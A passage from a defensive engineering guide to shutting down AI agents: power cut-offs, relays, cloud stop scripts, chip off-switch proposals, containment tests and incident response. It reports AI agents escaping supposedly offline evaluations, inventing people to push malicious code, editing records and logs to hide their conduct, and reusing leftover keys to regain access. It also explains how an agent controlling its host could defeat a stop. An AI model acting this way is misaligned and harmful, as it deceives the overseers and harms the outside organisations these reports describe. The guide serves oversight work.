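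Stopping the process or the VM loses the least work, so either suits an agent that has made an ordinary mistake. But both rely on the host's operating system, so an agent that controlled the host could prevent them. A BMC can usually send the operating system a shutdown request, which the operating system can block, or cut the server's power regardless, which is what the engineer needs in an emergency.

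HPE's *Power Off Compute Cabinets* takes staff through these levels on its Cray supercomputers. Staff first stop the users' jobs and the system software. They then send a power-off command, check which machines still show as on, and open the breakers by hand, sometimes with a screwdriver. HPE warns that the command can time out and leave some cabinets running. The command also requires a login token, so a fault in the login system could block it. Even with the breakers off, the power distribution units in a standard rack stay live until someone unplugs them or disconnects the building's supply.

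The options in the lower rows of the table affect more people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers unplugging a whole data centre from its main and backup power supplies, and notes that this would harm anyone else with important work there. It therefore advises against housing AI chips with other important computing, and describes unplugging only certain chips or servers as an alternative. In the maintenance agent's office, the room switch would also turn off the firewall, the bastion and probably the machine that stores the logs.

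### A BMC is also a networked computer

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, software and network connection, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is off. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, it works outside the operating system's control and has full access to the machine. This makes it convenient for cutting the server's power, but also a valuable target for attackers.

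In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to server manufacturers. An attacker could bypass the login check and use the BMC. AMI gave the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, the maximum severity score of 10.0. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw in that catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to apply the fix or stop using the product.

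CISA's notice does not describe the attacks, so administrators have no specific early sign to look for. An unfamiliar BMC account or a restart that nobody ordered would be good reason to investigate. The fix is a firmware update from the server's manufacturer, which is easy to miss because it usually arrives separately from operating system updates.

A separate management network reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The flaw involved the Redfish Host Interface, a connection between the BMC and the server it manages. Many servers have an internal connection like this, and on some, an administrator on the host can change the BMC's accounts without a BMC password. An agent that took over such a host might be able to lock the engineer out. She should disable the internal connection if the server allows it, and have another way to cut the power in either case.

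### Why a server can stay on

The BMC may ignore a command. OpenStack's *Hardware that cannot be powered off*, a specification for software that manages physical servers, describes some controllers as "notorious for ignoring power requests under certain conditions". These controllers use IPMI, an older standard for remote management. The specification also proposes a mode for servers that should never receive a power-off command, in which the software restarts them instead. The software would record the restart as successful even if an IPMI controller ignored it.

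OpenStack describes two further cases. Some data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors, have no power-off command and turn off only with the server that holds them. In other servers, the BMC shares a network card with the main machine, and the card loses power when the server turns off, so nobody can turn the server on again remotely. This is inconvenient for most servers but arguably an advantage for an agent's host. The more serious drawback of sharing a card is that the engineer's stop command has to travel over the same cable as the agent's traffic.

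Cutting power at the PDU avoids the BMC's faults, but a server with redundant power supplies stays on until every outlet feeding it is off. Suppose a server draws 300 watts, split evenly between two supplies. If the engineer turns off one outlet, its reading falls from 150 watts to zero, the other rises to 300, and the agent keeps running. HPE's standard racks typically have two PDUs to provide this redundancy, so the engineer has to turn off an outlet on each.

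**Batteries** can also keep a server running after its outlet is turned off. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) contains a battery that takes over when the mains fails. If someone has installed a small UPS between the PDU and the server, it will also take over when the outlet is turned off. A 200-watt-hour battery would run the 300-watt server for about 40 minutes. The first sign is that the outlet's power reading is zero but the server still responds. Moving the UPS between the mains and the PDU fixes the problem.

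A room's emergency power switch may not immediately shut down a server that has an internal battery. IBM's *Unit emergency power off*, last updated in 2014, describes such a server, which also has its own emergency switch. The room's switch disconnects the internal battery only if someone has connected the room's system to the server's switch. Otherwise it cuts only the mains, and in some configurations the server stays on for a short time. Few teams will have this server, but anyone who relies on a room switch should check where the batteries are and whether the switch disconnects them.

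Finally, the server may **turn itself back on**. Many servers can be set to stay off, turn on, or go back to their previous state when power returns. With the last option, a server that was running when someone cut its power will start again. PDU outlets often have the same three options. Timers in the server's firmware and wake-up signals from the network can also start a server that is shut down but still has power.

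### The maintenance agent's switch

In this example, the agent's host is an ordinary server that runs only the agent and has two power supplies, one fed by PDU A and the other by PDU B. The engineer needs a switch that cuts both feeds, stays off until someone resets it, and works even if the office network is down.

She starts with a management network, which needs only a cheap network switch, the BMC, the two PDUs and a small management computer. Neither the sandbox nor the host's ordinary network card has a route to it. The devices on it have their own passwords, so that an agent can't use a stolen office login here and an outage of the office login system can't prevent her from stopping the agent. If she wants to cut the power from home, she can add a router that uses the mobile phone network and require a hardware key to log in.

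Her PDU login should control only the host's two outlets. The same PDUs may feed the production database, and a wrong outlet number could turn it off. HPE similarly warns about accidentally including the management cabinet in a power-off command.

Between the outlets and the server, an electrician fits a relay, a switch that a magnetic coil holds closed:

```
  PDU A, outlet 4 ---> contact 1 ---> power supply 1 ---+

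|

+---> agent's host

|
  PDU B, outlet 4 ---> contact 2 ---> power supply 2 ---+

  The coil holds both contacts closed. It draws its current
  from just after contact 1, through the stop button.
```

If someone presses the stop button or the engineer turns off outlet A from the management computer, the coil loses its current and both contacts open. When the outlet comes back on, the contacts stay open because the coil gets no current until contact 1 closes, so somebody has to press a reset button beside the server. Workshop saws use much the same circuit so that they don't start by themselves after a power cut.

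The circuit is also fairly safe when it breaks, because a loose wire in the button's loop stops the server. However, a contact that has fused shut leaves the server running, so the engineer's script should turn off both outlets and then read the power on each. A failure of feed A now stops the server even though feed B still works, which is acceptable for a job that can miss a night. A team that doesn't want to install a relay can unplug the second power supply, use a single switched outlet and set it to stay off after a power failure.

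The stop button should be where everyone on the team can reach it, covered to prevent accidental presses and labelled with what it turns off. Nobody should need permission to press it. Pressing reset restores the electricity but should not start the server, so the firmware should keep the server off when power returns. Someone then has to press the server's own power button, and the start-up rules still apply.

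The button is no use if everyone is asleep, so the engineer can add a second small relay to the button's loop and connect it to the control machine that renews the lease. If the office firewall still detects traffic from the sandbox ten minutes after the last lease has expired, the control machine opens the loop. The control machine can cut the power but cannot restore it, so an intruder there could do little with the relay except cancel a night's updates.

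Once a month, during working hours, she tests the whole arrangement:

1. Set the control machine to contact the host once a second.
2. Turn off outlet A only. Both power readings should fall to zero, and the host should stop answering within seconds.
3. Turn outlet A back on. The host should still have no power.
4. Press reset. The readings should rise by a few watts for the BMC, and the server should stay off.
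5. Press the server's power button. The server should start, but the agent should not.
6. Repeat the test with the stop button, and then with the control machine's relay.

She should write down how long each stop took. If a stop takes longer than earlier ones or a reading doesn't reach zero, the agent should not run again until someone finds the cause. A sudden power cut can damage files, but the sandbox starts from a clean image every night, so the test risks very little.

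### A cheap version for one machine at home

Someone who runs an agent on a single computer at home can get most of this protection from a power strip with a switch. The computer should be a desktop or another machine without a battery, because a laptop may run for hours after someone unplugs it. Nothing else should be plugged into the strip, so that nobody hesitates to switch it off. In the firmware settings, the owner should set the computer to stay off when power returns and disable wake-up over the network.

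When nobody is watching overnight, a mechanical plug timer can cut the power after the job should have finished. It usually costs less than $20 and has no software for an agent to reach. Most of these timers turn the power on again later, so the computer's firmware needs to be set to keep it off when power returns. Some small computers don't have that setting, such as the Raspberry Pi that Huang used for his agent, which normally starts as soon as it gets power. For these computers, the owner can use a countdown timer that stays off until someone presses it.

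A Wi-Fi smart plug is a worse choice because it shares the home network with the agent. If the owner has ever logged in to the plug's app or website on the agent's computer, the agent may be able to turn the plug back on. Anyone who needs remote control should put the plug on a guest network and manage it only from a phone.

The test takes two minutes. The owner turns off the power strip while the computer is running, waits a minute, turns the strip back on and checks that the computer stays off.

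### What a power cut leaves running

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that an AI system can be difficult to shut down because it is spread across many machines, or because it is doing something critical, such as driving, that another system has to take over. The maintenance agent has neither problem, since it runs on one machine and nobody depends on it overnight.

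Some agents spread to other machines. An agent with access to a computing cluster may have submitted jobs that run on other servers. Software such as Kubernetes can also treat a machine that loses power as a fault and start a replacement copy of the agent elsewhere. A power cut at OpenAI would not have stopped any program that its agents had left running at Hugging Face.

Credentials stay valid after the host loses power. Cutting the power also stops the maintenance agent's broker and key agent, but an engineer who suspects that the agent took over the host should assume that it copied every secret it could read there. She therefore has to revoke all of the agent's credentials and the login that the broker uses to get new tokens. Otherwise a credential such as the model provider's key could keep working for up to 90 days.

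Cutting the agent's power may not stop actions it has already started. If the power goes off just after the agent asks server A to restart the service, server A will probably complete the restart.

#### Agents in a rented cloud

A cloud customer can't reach the power switch. The nearest substitute is the provider's control system, through which customers create and delete machines, used with a login that the agent has never had. To make this work, the customer should set up several things in advance:

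- **A separate cloud account for the agent**, so that a stop can cover everything in the account without anyone having to find each machine first.
- **A higher-level administrator account** that can block the agent's account from creating machines. Otherwise an automatic scaling rule may replace each machine as soon as someone stops it.
- **A script that force-stops everything** in the account, in every region, including scheduled jobs and short-lived functions. It should leave the disks in place for investigators.
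- **A way to cancel the agent's credentials**, including temporary ones that the provider has already issued.

The agent's login must have no access to the administrator account. The script should run from a computer outside the cloud, and the customer should test it regularly because providers add new kinds of service that an old script won't cover. A spending alert is not an adequate substitute because billing figures can arrive hours late.

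The customer should also know how to reach the provider in an emergency. Providers can suspend a whole account, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this kind of access control among the measures already in use. But all of these methods depend on the provider's software and staff, so a customer who needs a switch that works without them has to run the agent on their own hardware.

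With a fully hosted agent, the customer may have no machines to stop. They can cancel the session, revoke the agent's key and disconnect the agent from their code, email and other services. The provider's computers may keep running the agent for a while, but it can no longer reach the customer's systems through those connections.

### Off-switches built into chips

A PDU is useful only if somebody knows where the machine is and controls its power. Some engineers and researchers therefore want to build off-switches into AI chips or the systems around them. Nobody has yet published a working version of the more ambitious designs.

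Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for hardware switches at a conference in Santa Clara. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho said that most safety work is in software and "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He wanted to make sure that cutting the power would work, though he did not claim that it had stopped working. OpenAI's proposals included real-time kill switches in groups of AI machines and measurements that could reveal abnormal behaviour.

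Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design in which thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like this:

1. When the chip turns on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which could be a regulator.
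3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. An old licence does not work, because the number is different each time.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations fail.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 chip. To use a stolen chip, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

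The design is effectively a lease in hardware, and the main weakness of a lease is that it stays valid until it expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but a chip could then also keep working for days after the authoriser decided to stop it. That delay is reasonable for stolen chips in an unknown location, the problem the design mainly addresses, but it is far too long for an agent that is deleting a database.

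| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| BMCs, switched PDUs, breakers and emergency power-off | In wide use |
| Secure start-up and signed status reports on AI chips | Available on some chips, including the H100 |
| Licences enforced by existing chips' firmware | Proposed |
| Security blocks built into new chips | Proposed |
| Hardware that slows a chip by degrees | Proposed |

The firmware version would be quicker to introduce. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. But someone with physical access to the chip might be able to defeat it. Ansari mentions a related design in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance, and compares it to a product Intel already sells to unlock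 processor features.

Ansari considers embedded off-switches plausible but still in need of research. He cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a closely related technology, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. On that schedule, chips with such controls would become common five and a half to eight years after a manufacturer began work.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing a chip by restricting its memory, with the amount of restriction depending on the kind of work. Mistakenly slowing a chip would do less harm than mistakenly shutting it down. But a slower agent could still misuse its permissions, so throttling can't replace an emergency stop.

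### NVIDIA's objections

In NVIDIA's August 2025 article *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its security chief, David Reber Jr., argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could disable equipment everywhere. The company's chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. Reber compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that let the authorities read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

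NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this dispute, since customers abroad may avoid chips that the US government could turn off. The argument about a single point of failure is still good, and Petrie's own analysis supports much of it. A thief who stole the authoriser's keys could approve unlimited use of the chips. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

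But Ho and Reber are partly talking about different switches. Ho wants a company to be able to stop its own machines. Reber objects mainly to controls that let someone else disable a chip without its owner's knowledge or consent, and he accepts optional software that the owner controls. A switch that only the data centre's operator could use would meet Ho's aim and avoid most of Reber's objections, though a flaw in it could still let an attacker in.

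US legislation has so far concentrated on locating chips. The Chip Security Act would address the smuggling of chips to countries such as China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes, which appears in the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), provides only that the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. Manufacturers could still add one voluntarily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the bill would also have the department study further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch.

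Representative Huizenga's June 2026 version of the Act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, begins with a study of possible security mechanisms. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

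NVIDIA has meanwhile moved towards tracking chips on its own. In December 2025 it described its fleet-monitoring software as optional and unable to change how a chip works. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that a year later NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covered more than 100,000 chips. Locating a chip does not turn it off, but the change shows that an optional feature can become a condition of sale within a year.

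### If an attacker gets the switch

The risk of a switch depends on how much it can turn off. An intruder who gained control of the maintenance agent's switch could only cancel some nightly updates, so the engineer should make stopping easy and accept a few false alarms. A room switch can interrupt a whole company's work, so it needs a cover, a camera and perhaps a guard, although an attacker would have to be in the building to use it. Someone with a stolen key for a chip-level switch might affect a million chips at once from anywhere.

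Petrie suggests dividing the authority among several parties. This helps, but requiring more signatures makes the chips harder to misuse and easier to disable. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys to approve licences, and someone who wanted to disable the chips would have to block three organisations, leaving only two able to sign. If a licence needed all five signatures, the thief would have to steal five keys, but blocking one organisation would disable every chip.

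Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were stolen, but it would not settle who should hold the keys. Ansari considers this question the main obstacle to remote disabling, because many states will refuse to let one party control a switch that can disable their computers, and nobody has worked out in detail how to share that control.

The choice is easier for a team that runs its own agents, because a switched PDU, a relay and a button can stop the machine in seconds, and nobody outside the building needs a key to them.

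## Testing the limits and stopping an agent

The engineer tests the maintenance agent's power switch every month. She also has to check the network rules, logins and start-up rules, because a limit can be missing for months before anyone notices. In 2026, AI companies discovered that models they had described as offline had live internet access, and that some of these models had used it to break into real organisations.

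### Limits that nobody had checked

The break-ins happened in tests with Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models for their developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In six runs, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

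In four of those runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. The model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, the model published a malicious package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

No alarm had flagged the three cases. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and found them all by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

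A single request to an outside address before the first run would probably have exposed the fault. Finding it afterwards meant searching for six runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic says that checking every internet path, monitoring runs live and reviewing the logs more closely are among the measures that could have helped. According to Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026), Irregular also blamed human oversight rather than its containment technology.

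The same fault affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website at Irregular because the site's name matched the fictional target's. Irregular has also reported related incidents with other AI companies' models in the same environment.

The false statement in the prompt made matters worse by leading the models to mistake the real systems they found for part of the exercise. At one point, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A prompt should mention only limits that somebody has tested.

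*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a different failure. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

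Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates do not reliably predict how the models behave elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent.

A connection test would not have helped AISI, because the connection was supposed to work. Only the prompt limited what the agents could do with it. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Irregular had to close a connection it hadn't meant to open, whereas AISI had to decide what its agents could do online and build controls to enforce it. AISI is now adding detailed network rules and monitoring that can block an action during a run. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler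 likewise treats the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as separate kinds of failure that need different remedies.

The maintenance agent has no instructions to hack anything, but a typo in a firewall rule leaves the same gap for a harmless agent as for a dangerous one, and the tests take only minutes.

### Seven tests for the maintenance agent

The engineer needs a small test server outside the office and a domain whose name server she controls. She should write down the expected results before she starts so she isn't tempted to explain away a surprise.

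| Test | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an approved package from the mirror | The package arrives, and the filter logs the request | The network is down, so the failures below prove nothing |
| Contact the test server, by name and by numerical address | Both attempts fail, and the test server records nothing | A gap in the allowlist or a filter that isn't running |
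| Look up a new name under the test domain | No address comes back, and the domain's name server records no query | The resolver forwards queries |
| Log in to server A without going through the bastion | The connection fails | A second route to the servers |
| List every credential that the agent can see | Three placeholders and one key-agent socket | Someone has left a login in the sandbox |
| Put an error in the filter's rules file, then start the agent | The agent does not start | The agent can run without its firewall |
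| Turn off outlet A | Both power readings fall to zero, and the host stays off when the outlet comes back on | A battery, a second power feed or a fused contact |

The harness should start an ordinary script to run the first five tests, so that the script has the same access as the agent's commands. The agent should not run the tests itself, because it might skip one or misreport the result. OpenAI found that models in its July incident sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating. The test server's records are the best evidence, because a request that doesn't appear in them did not arrive, whatever the sandbox's output shows.

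The engineer should also check that the test server is working by contacting it from her laptop just before the test. If the server is down, the test connection will fail even if the firewall would have allowed it.

#### Assuming the sandbox is lost

Next she should repeat the first five tests as an administrator inside a copy of the sandbox, with the harness's restrictions turned off. The results should be the same, because the controls that matter are outside the sandbox. The rule about which program may connect is a known exception.

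Then she should assume that the agent has taken over the host as well. With the agent off, she disables the host's filter and runs the tests from the host itself. Only this run tests the office firewall, because the host's filter normally blocks forbidden requests before they reach the firewall. The office firewall should still block the test server, and the internal servers should still refuse a direct login. The credentials test will give much worse results, because the broker's tokens are on the host. Its output lists what she would have to revoke after a real break-in. Afterwards she turns the filter back on and repeats the ordinary tests to check that it works.

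#### When to test again

She should rerun the tests after any change to the firewalls, the mirror, the bastion, the harness or the sandbox image. She should also rerun them for each new model, even if nothing else has changed. AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

A monthly run is also worthwhile, because people may not recognise the change that matters. OpenAI observes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

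If another company hosts the agent, the engineer should run the tests in that company's environment instead of relying on the company's description of it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. OpenAI is now reviewing how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

### The order of a stop

Suppose a test fails, or an alert arrives at 02:10 that the agent has tried to contact twenty new addresses. The engineer should have the steps for a stop on paper, because nobody works them out well at that hour:

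1. **Cut egress.** She blocks all traffic from the agent's machine at the office firewall, including connections that are already open, and leaves only the path she uses to manage it. This is the quickest step and the easiest to undo. It also cuts the agent off from its model, so the agent can't choose any further actions, although programs it has already started keep running.
2. **Revoke credentials.** She disables the agent's accounts on the code server, the mirror and the bastion, and deletes its key at the model provider. She does this from her own computer, because a copied credential would still work from somewhere else after step 1.
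3. **Suspend and preserve.** She pauses the sandbox's virtual machine and saves its memory and disk to a file. At 500 MB a second, 4 GB of memory takes eight seconds. The file may contain secrets, so she stores it as carefully as a password.
4. **Block restarts.** She records the stop on the control machine, turns off the host's timer and checks for other copies of the agent.
5. **Cut power if any step fails.** If she can't confirm a step within two minutes, she turns off the outlets.

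She should confirm each step from outside the agent's machine. For example, the firewall's traffic count should stop rising after step 1.

Step 2 has to include anything that can create new credentials. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access to the package mirror by using a signing key that earlier agents had left in its storage. OpenAI notes that the key let the agents create new administrator credentials at any time. Deleting accounts or changing passwords doesn't shut out anyone who has such a key, so the team has to replace the key.

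Step 3 comes before step 4 because evidence can be lost when the lease runs out. While an alert is open, that happens within ten minutes, and the resulting shutdown erases the sandbox's memory. The engineer should set the lease enforcer to copy the memory first, but to shut the sandbox down after 30 seconds even if the copy fails.

Evidence on other companies' systems can disappear too. In the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. If the maintenance agent has reached anyone else's system, the engineer should tell the owner that day and ask them to keep their logs.

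It is easy to miss a copy in step 4. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that every job using the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack had stopped. Staff then found another version from the same family that had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. The maintenance agent has only one copy on one machine, but a team with dozens of agents needs an up-to-date list of where each one runs.

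### When to change the order

The usual order suits an agent that may be doing harm over the network. In some cases another order is better:

- **Someone is using a stolen credential from another machine.** Revoke it first, because blocking the agent's network does nothing to the thief.
- **The damage is on the machine itself.** If the agent is wiping a disk that holds the only copy of something, cut the power at once and accept the loss of whatever was in memory.
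- **The agent may control the host.** Cut egress at the office firewall, revoke the credentials and then cut the power. The host could report that it had suspended the sandbox when it hadn't.
- **The evidence may vanish.** When the harness can't reach its model, it may exit with an error, and the host may start a clean copy two minutes later. If revoking credentials will take longer than that, suspend the sandbox first.
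- **Stopping halfway is dangerous.** An agent that is changing the structure of a database or running equipment may need to finish one operation or hand over to a person. The team should identify these operations in advance and set a time limit for each.

A colleague who doesn't know the procedure should just press the stop button. This may destroy some evidence, but that loss is acceptable for a nightly restart.

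### How long a stop takes

The time from the first bad action to the end of the run has three parts: noticing the problem, deciding to stop and carrying out the stop. People often assume that the decision takes longest, but the incidents of 2026 only partly support this:

| Incident | Time to notice | Time from then until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's runs at Irregular | About three months | The same day |
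| AISI's runs | Up to three days | About an hour |
| OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face breach | Very little, since an internal team noticed around the first internet access on 26 May | About eight weeks, to 20 July |
| OpenAI's training run in September | 15 minutes | Roughly two hours |

Anthropic and AISI acted quickly once they knew, but neither had monitoring designed to catch the problem as it happened. AISI's alert came from its general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. OpenAI had early signs, including the 27 June alert, but most of its delay came from deciding what they meant. A team should therefore work on detecting problems first, and on making decisions once its alarms are reliable.

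The table below gives estimated times for the maintenance agent if it starts misbehaving at 02:10. The estimates assume that the agent issues one command every ten seconds, and they do not yet account for the lease.

| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Commands issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the log at 09:00 | 6 h 50 min | 10 min | 5 min | 7 h 5 min | 2,550 |
| An alert wakes an engineer | 1 min | 30 min | 5 min | 36 min | 216 |
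| An alert triggers the stop | 1 min | None | 1 min | 2 min | 12 |

In the second row, the decision takes five-sixths of the time. The engineer spends most of those 30 minutes waking up, finding a laptop and reading logs, so a faster firewall would save almost no time. A rule that lets her stop the run before she understands the problem would save much more.

The lease limits the first two totals. If no alert fires, the run ends by 03:00, after at most 50 minutes. If an alert fires, the run ends within about 11 minutes, even if the engineer sleeps through the call.

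Even two minutes is too slow for some failures, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, which no alarm could have prevented.

These estimates are guesses until the team holds a drill. Twice a year, a harmless script in the sandbox can try twenty forbidden addresses while a colleague times the response. At least one drill should happen at night, when the agent runs. The likely problems are mundane, such as an out-of-date phone number or an expired firewall login.

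### Who may stop a run, and what a false alarm costs

Anyone on the team, or anyone who looks after the code server, the mirror or the bastion, should be able to stop a run of the maintenance agent without asking permission. The start-up rules already limit who may let it start again. People outside the company may notice a problem first, so the team should also publish a contact address that somebody reads.

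The person on call needs to know what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also setting out who may isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart.

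Thirty minutes is reasonable for a complicated research system, where innocent activity can look alarming, but too long for the maintenance agent, which has no reason to contact a new address. The engineer should stop that agent first and investigate in the morning.

A simple calculation shows how unreliable an alarm can be and still justify a stop. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the cost of the harm that a prompt stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when:

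```
p × H > C
```

Suppose a needless stop costs $100, for an hour of the engineer's time and a day's delay to the updates, and a prompt stop would prevent $20,000 of damage. The probability *p* that the alarm is real has to exceed 100 / 20,000, or 0.5%, so the engineer should stop the run even if 99 of every 100 such alarms are false. For a large training run, a needless stop might cost $500,000 and a prompt one might prevent $5 million of harm, so *p* would have to be at least 10%.

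The formula leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms on people. An engineer woken twice a week by false alarms will start ignoring the phone or raise the alarm threshold. She should record the cause of each one and correct the rule that produced it. Suspending the agent also loses less work than ending its run, because a long job can often resume from where it paused.

### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

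OpenAI told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, in a letter that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Casar's reply (2026) dates the letter to 31 August, though it became news in early September. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company plans graded responses, with fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the eventual goal. For now, people decide whether to shut a system down. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation if paged staff don't respond quickly.

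The events before the Hugging Face breach are the best argument for stopping agents automatically. Casar complains that OpenAI let evaluations continue after its security systems raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI's account differs slightly on the second alert, saying that it took the mirror offline and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. In both accounts, people saw the warnings and chose to continue. An automatic rule would not have depended on people who may be tired, busy or reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work.

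OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved its detection after studying the incident, so the system may still miss a new kind of attack.

Automation can't make up for poor detection. At AISI, an automatic stop triggered by the Tor traffic would have come on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, and would have saved less than an hour. The stop mechanism can also fail, as OpenAI's did in September.

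Automatic stops also give attackers a way to shut an agent down. If twenty refused connections end a run, anyone who can slip a package into the mirror can cancel the night's updates by having the package attempt twenty forbidden connections. This hardly matters for the maintenance agent, but stopping an agent that manages a hospital's network at the wrong moment could injure someone.

Whether the control machine or a person should decide to stop the maintenance agent depends on how clear the signal is and how much harm a needless stop could do. The control machine can safely stop the agent by itself when it detects a forbidden connection, an altered configuration or an unexpected login, because these are simple facts it can check from outside the sandbox. A vaguer sign, such as a monitoring model flagging the agent as possibly deceptive, should alert a person, and the run should pause if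 nobody responds within a short deadline.

If suddenly stopping an agent could hurt people, the automatic response should be milder. It could remove the agent's ability to make changes but let it keep reading data while a person or a simpler program takes over.

### What the law requires

A bill in the United States and a law in the European Union deal with shutdown powers. Both could affect the company that supplies the model, but neither covers how a small team would stop its maintenance agent.

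#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. On 3 September, Reuters described the bill as pending in the House. Any later votes or amendments would appear in the congressional record.

Lieu's 13 July draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so these thresholds could change.

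Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or kinds of use;
- shut the whole system down.

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

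After such an incident, the department could order a company to act, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

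Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

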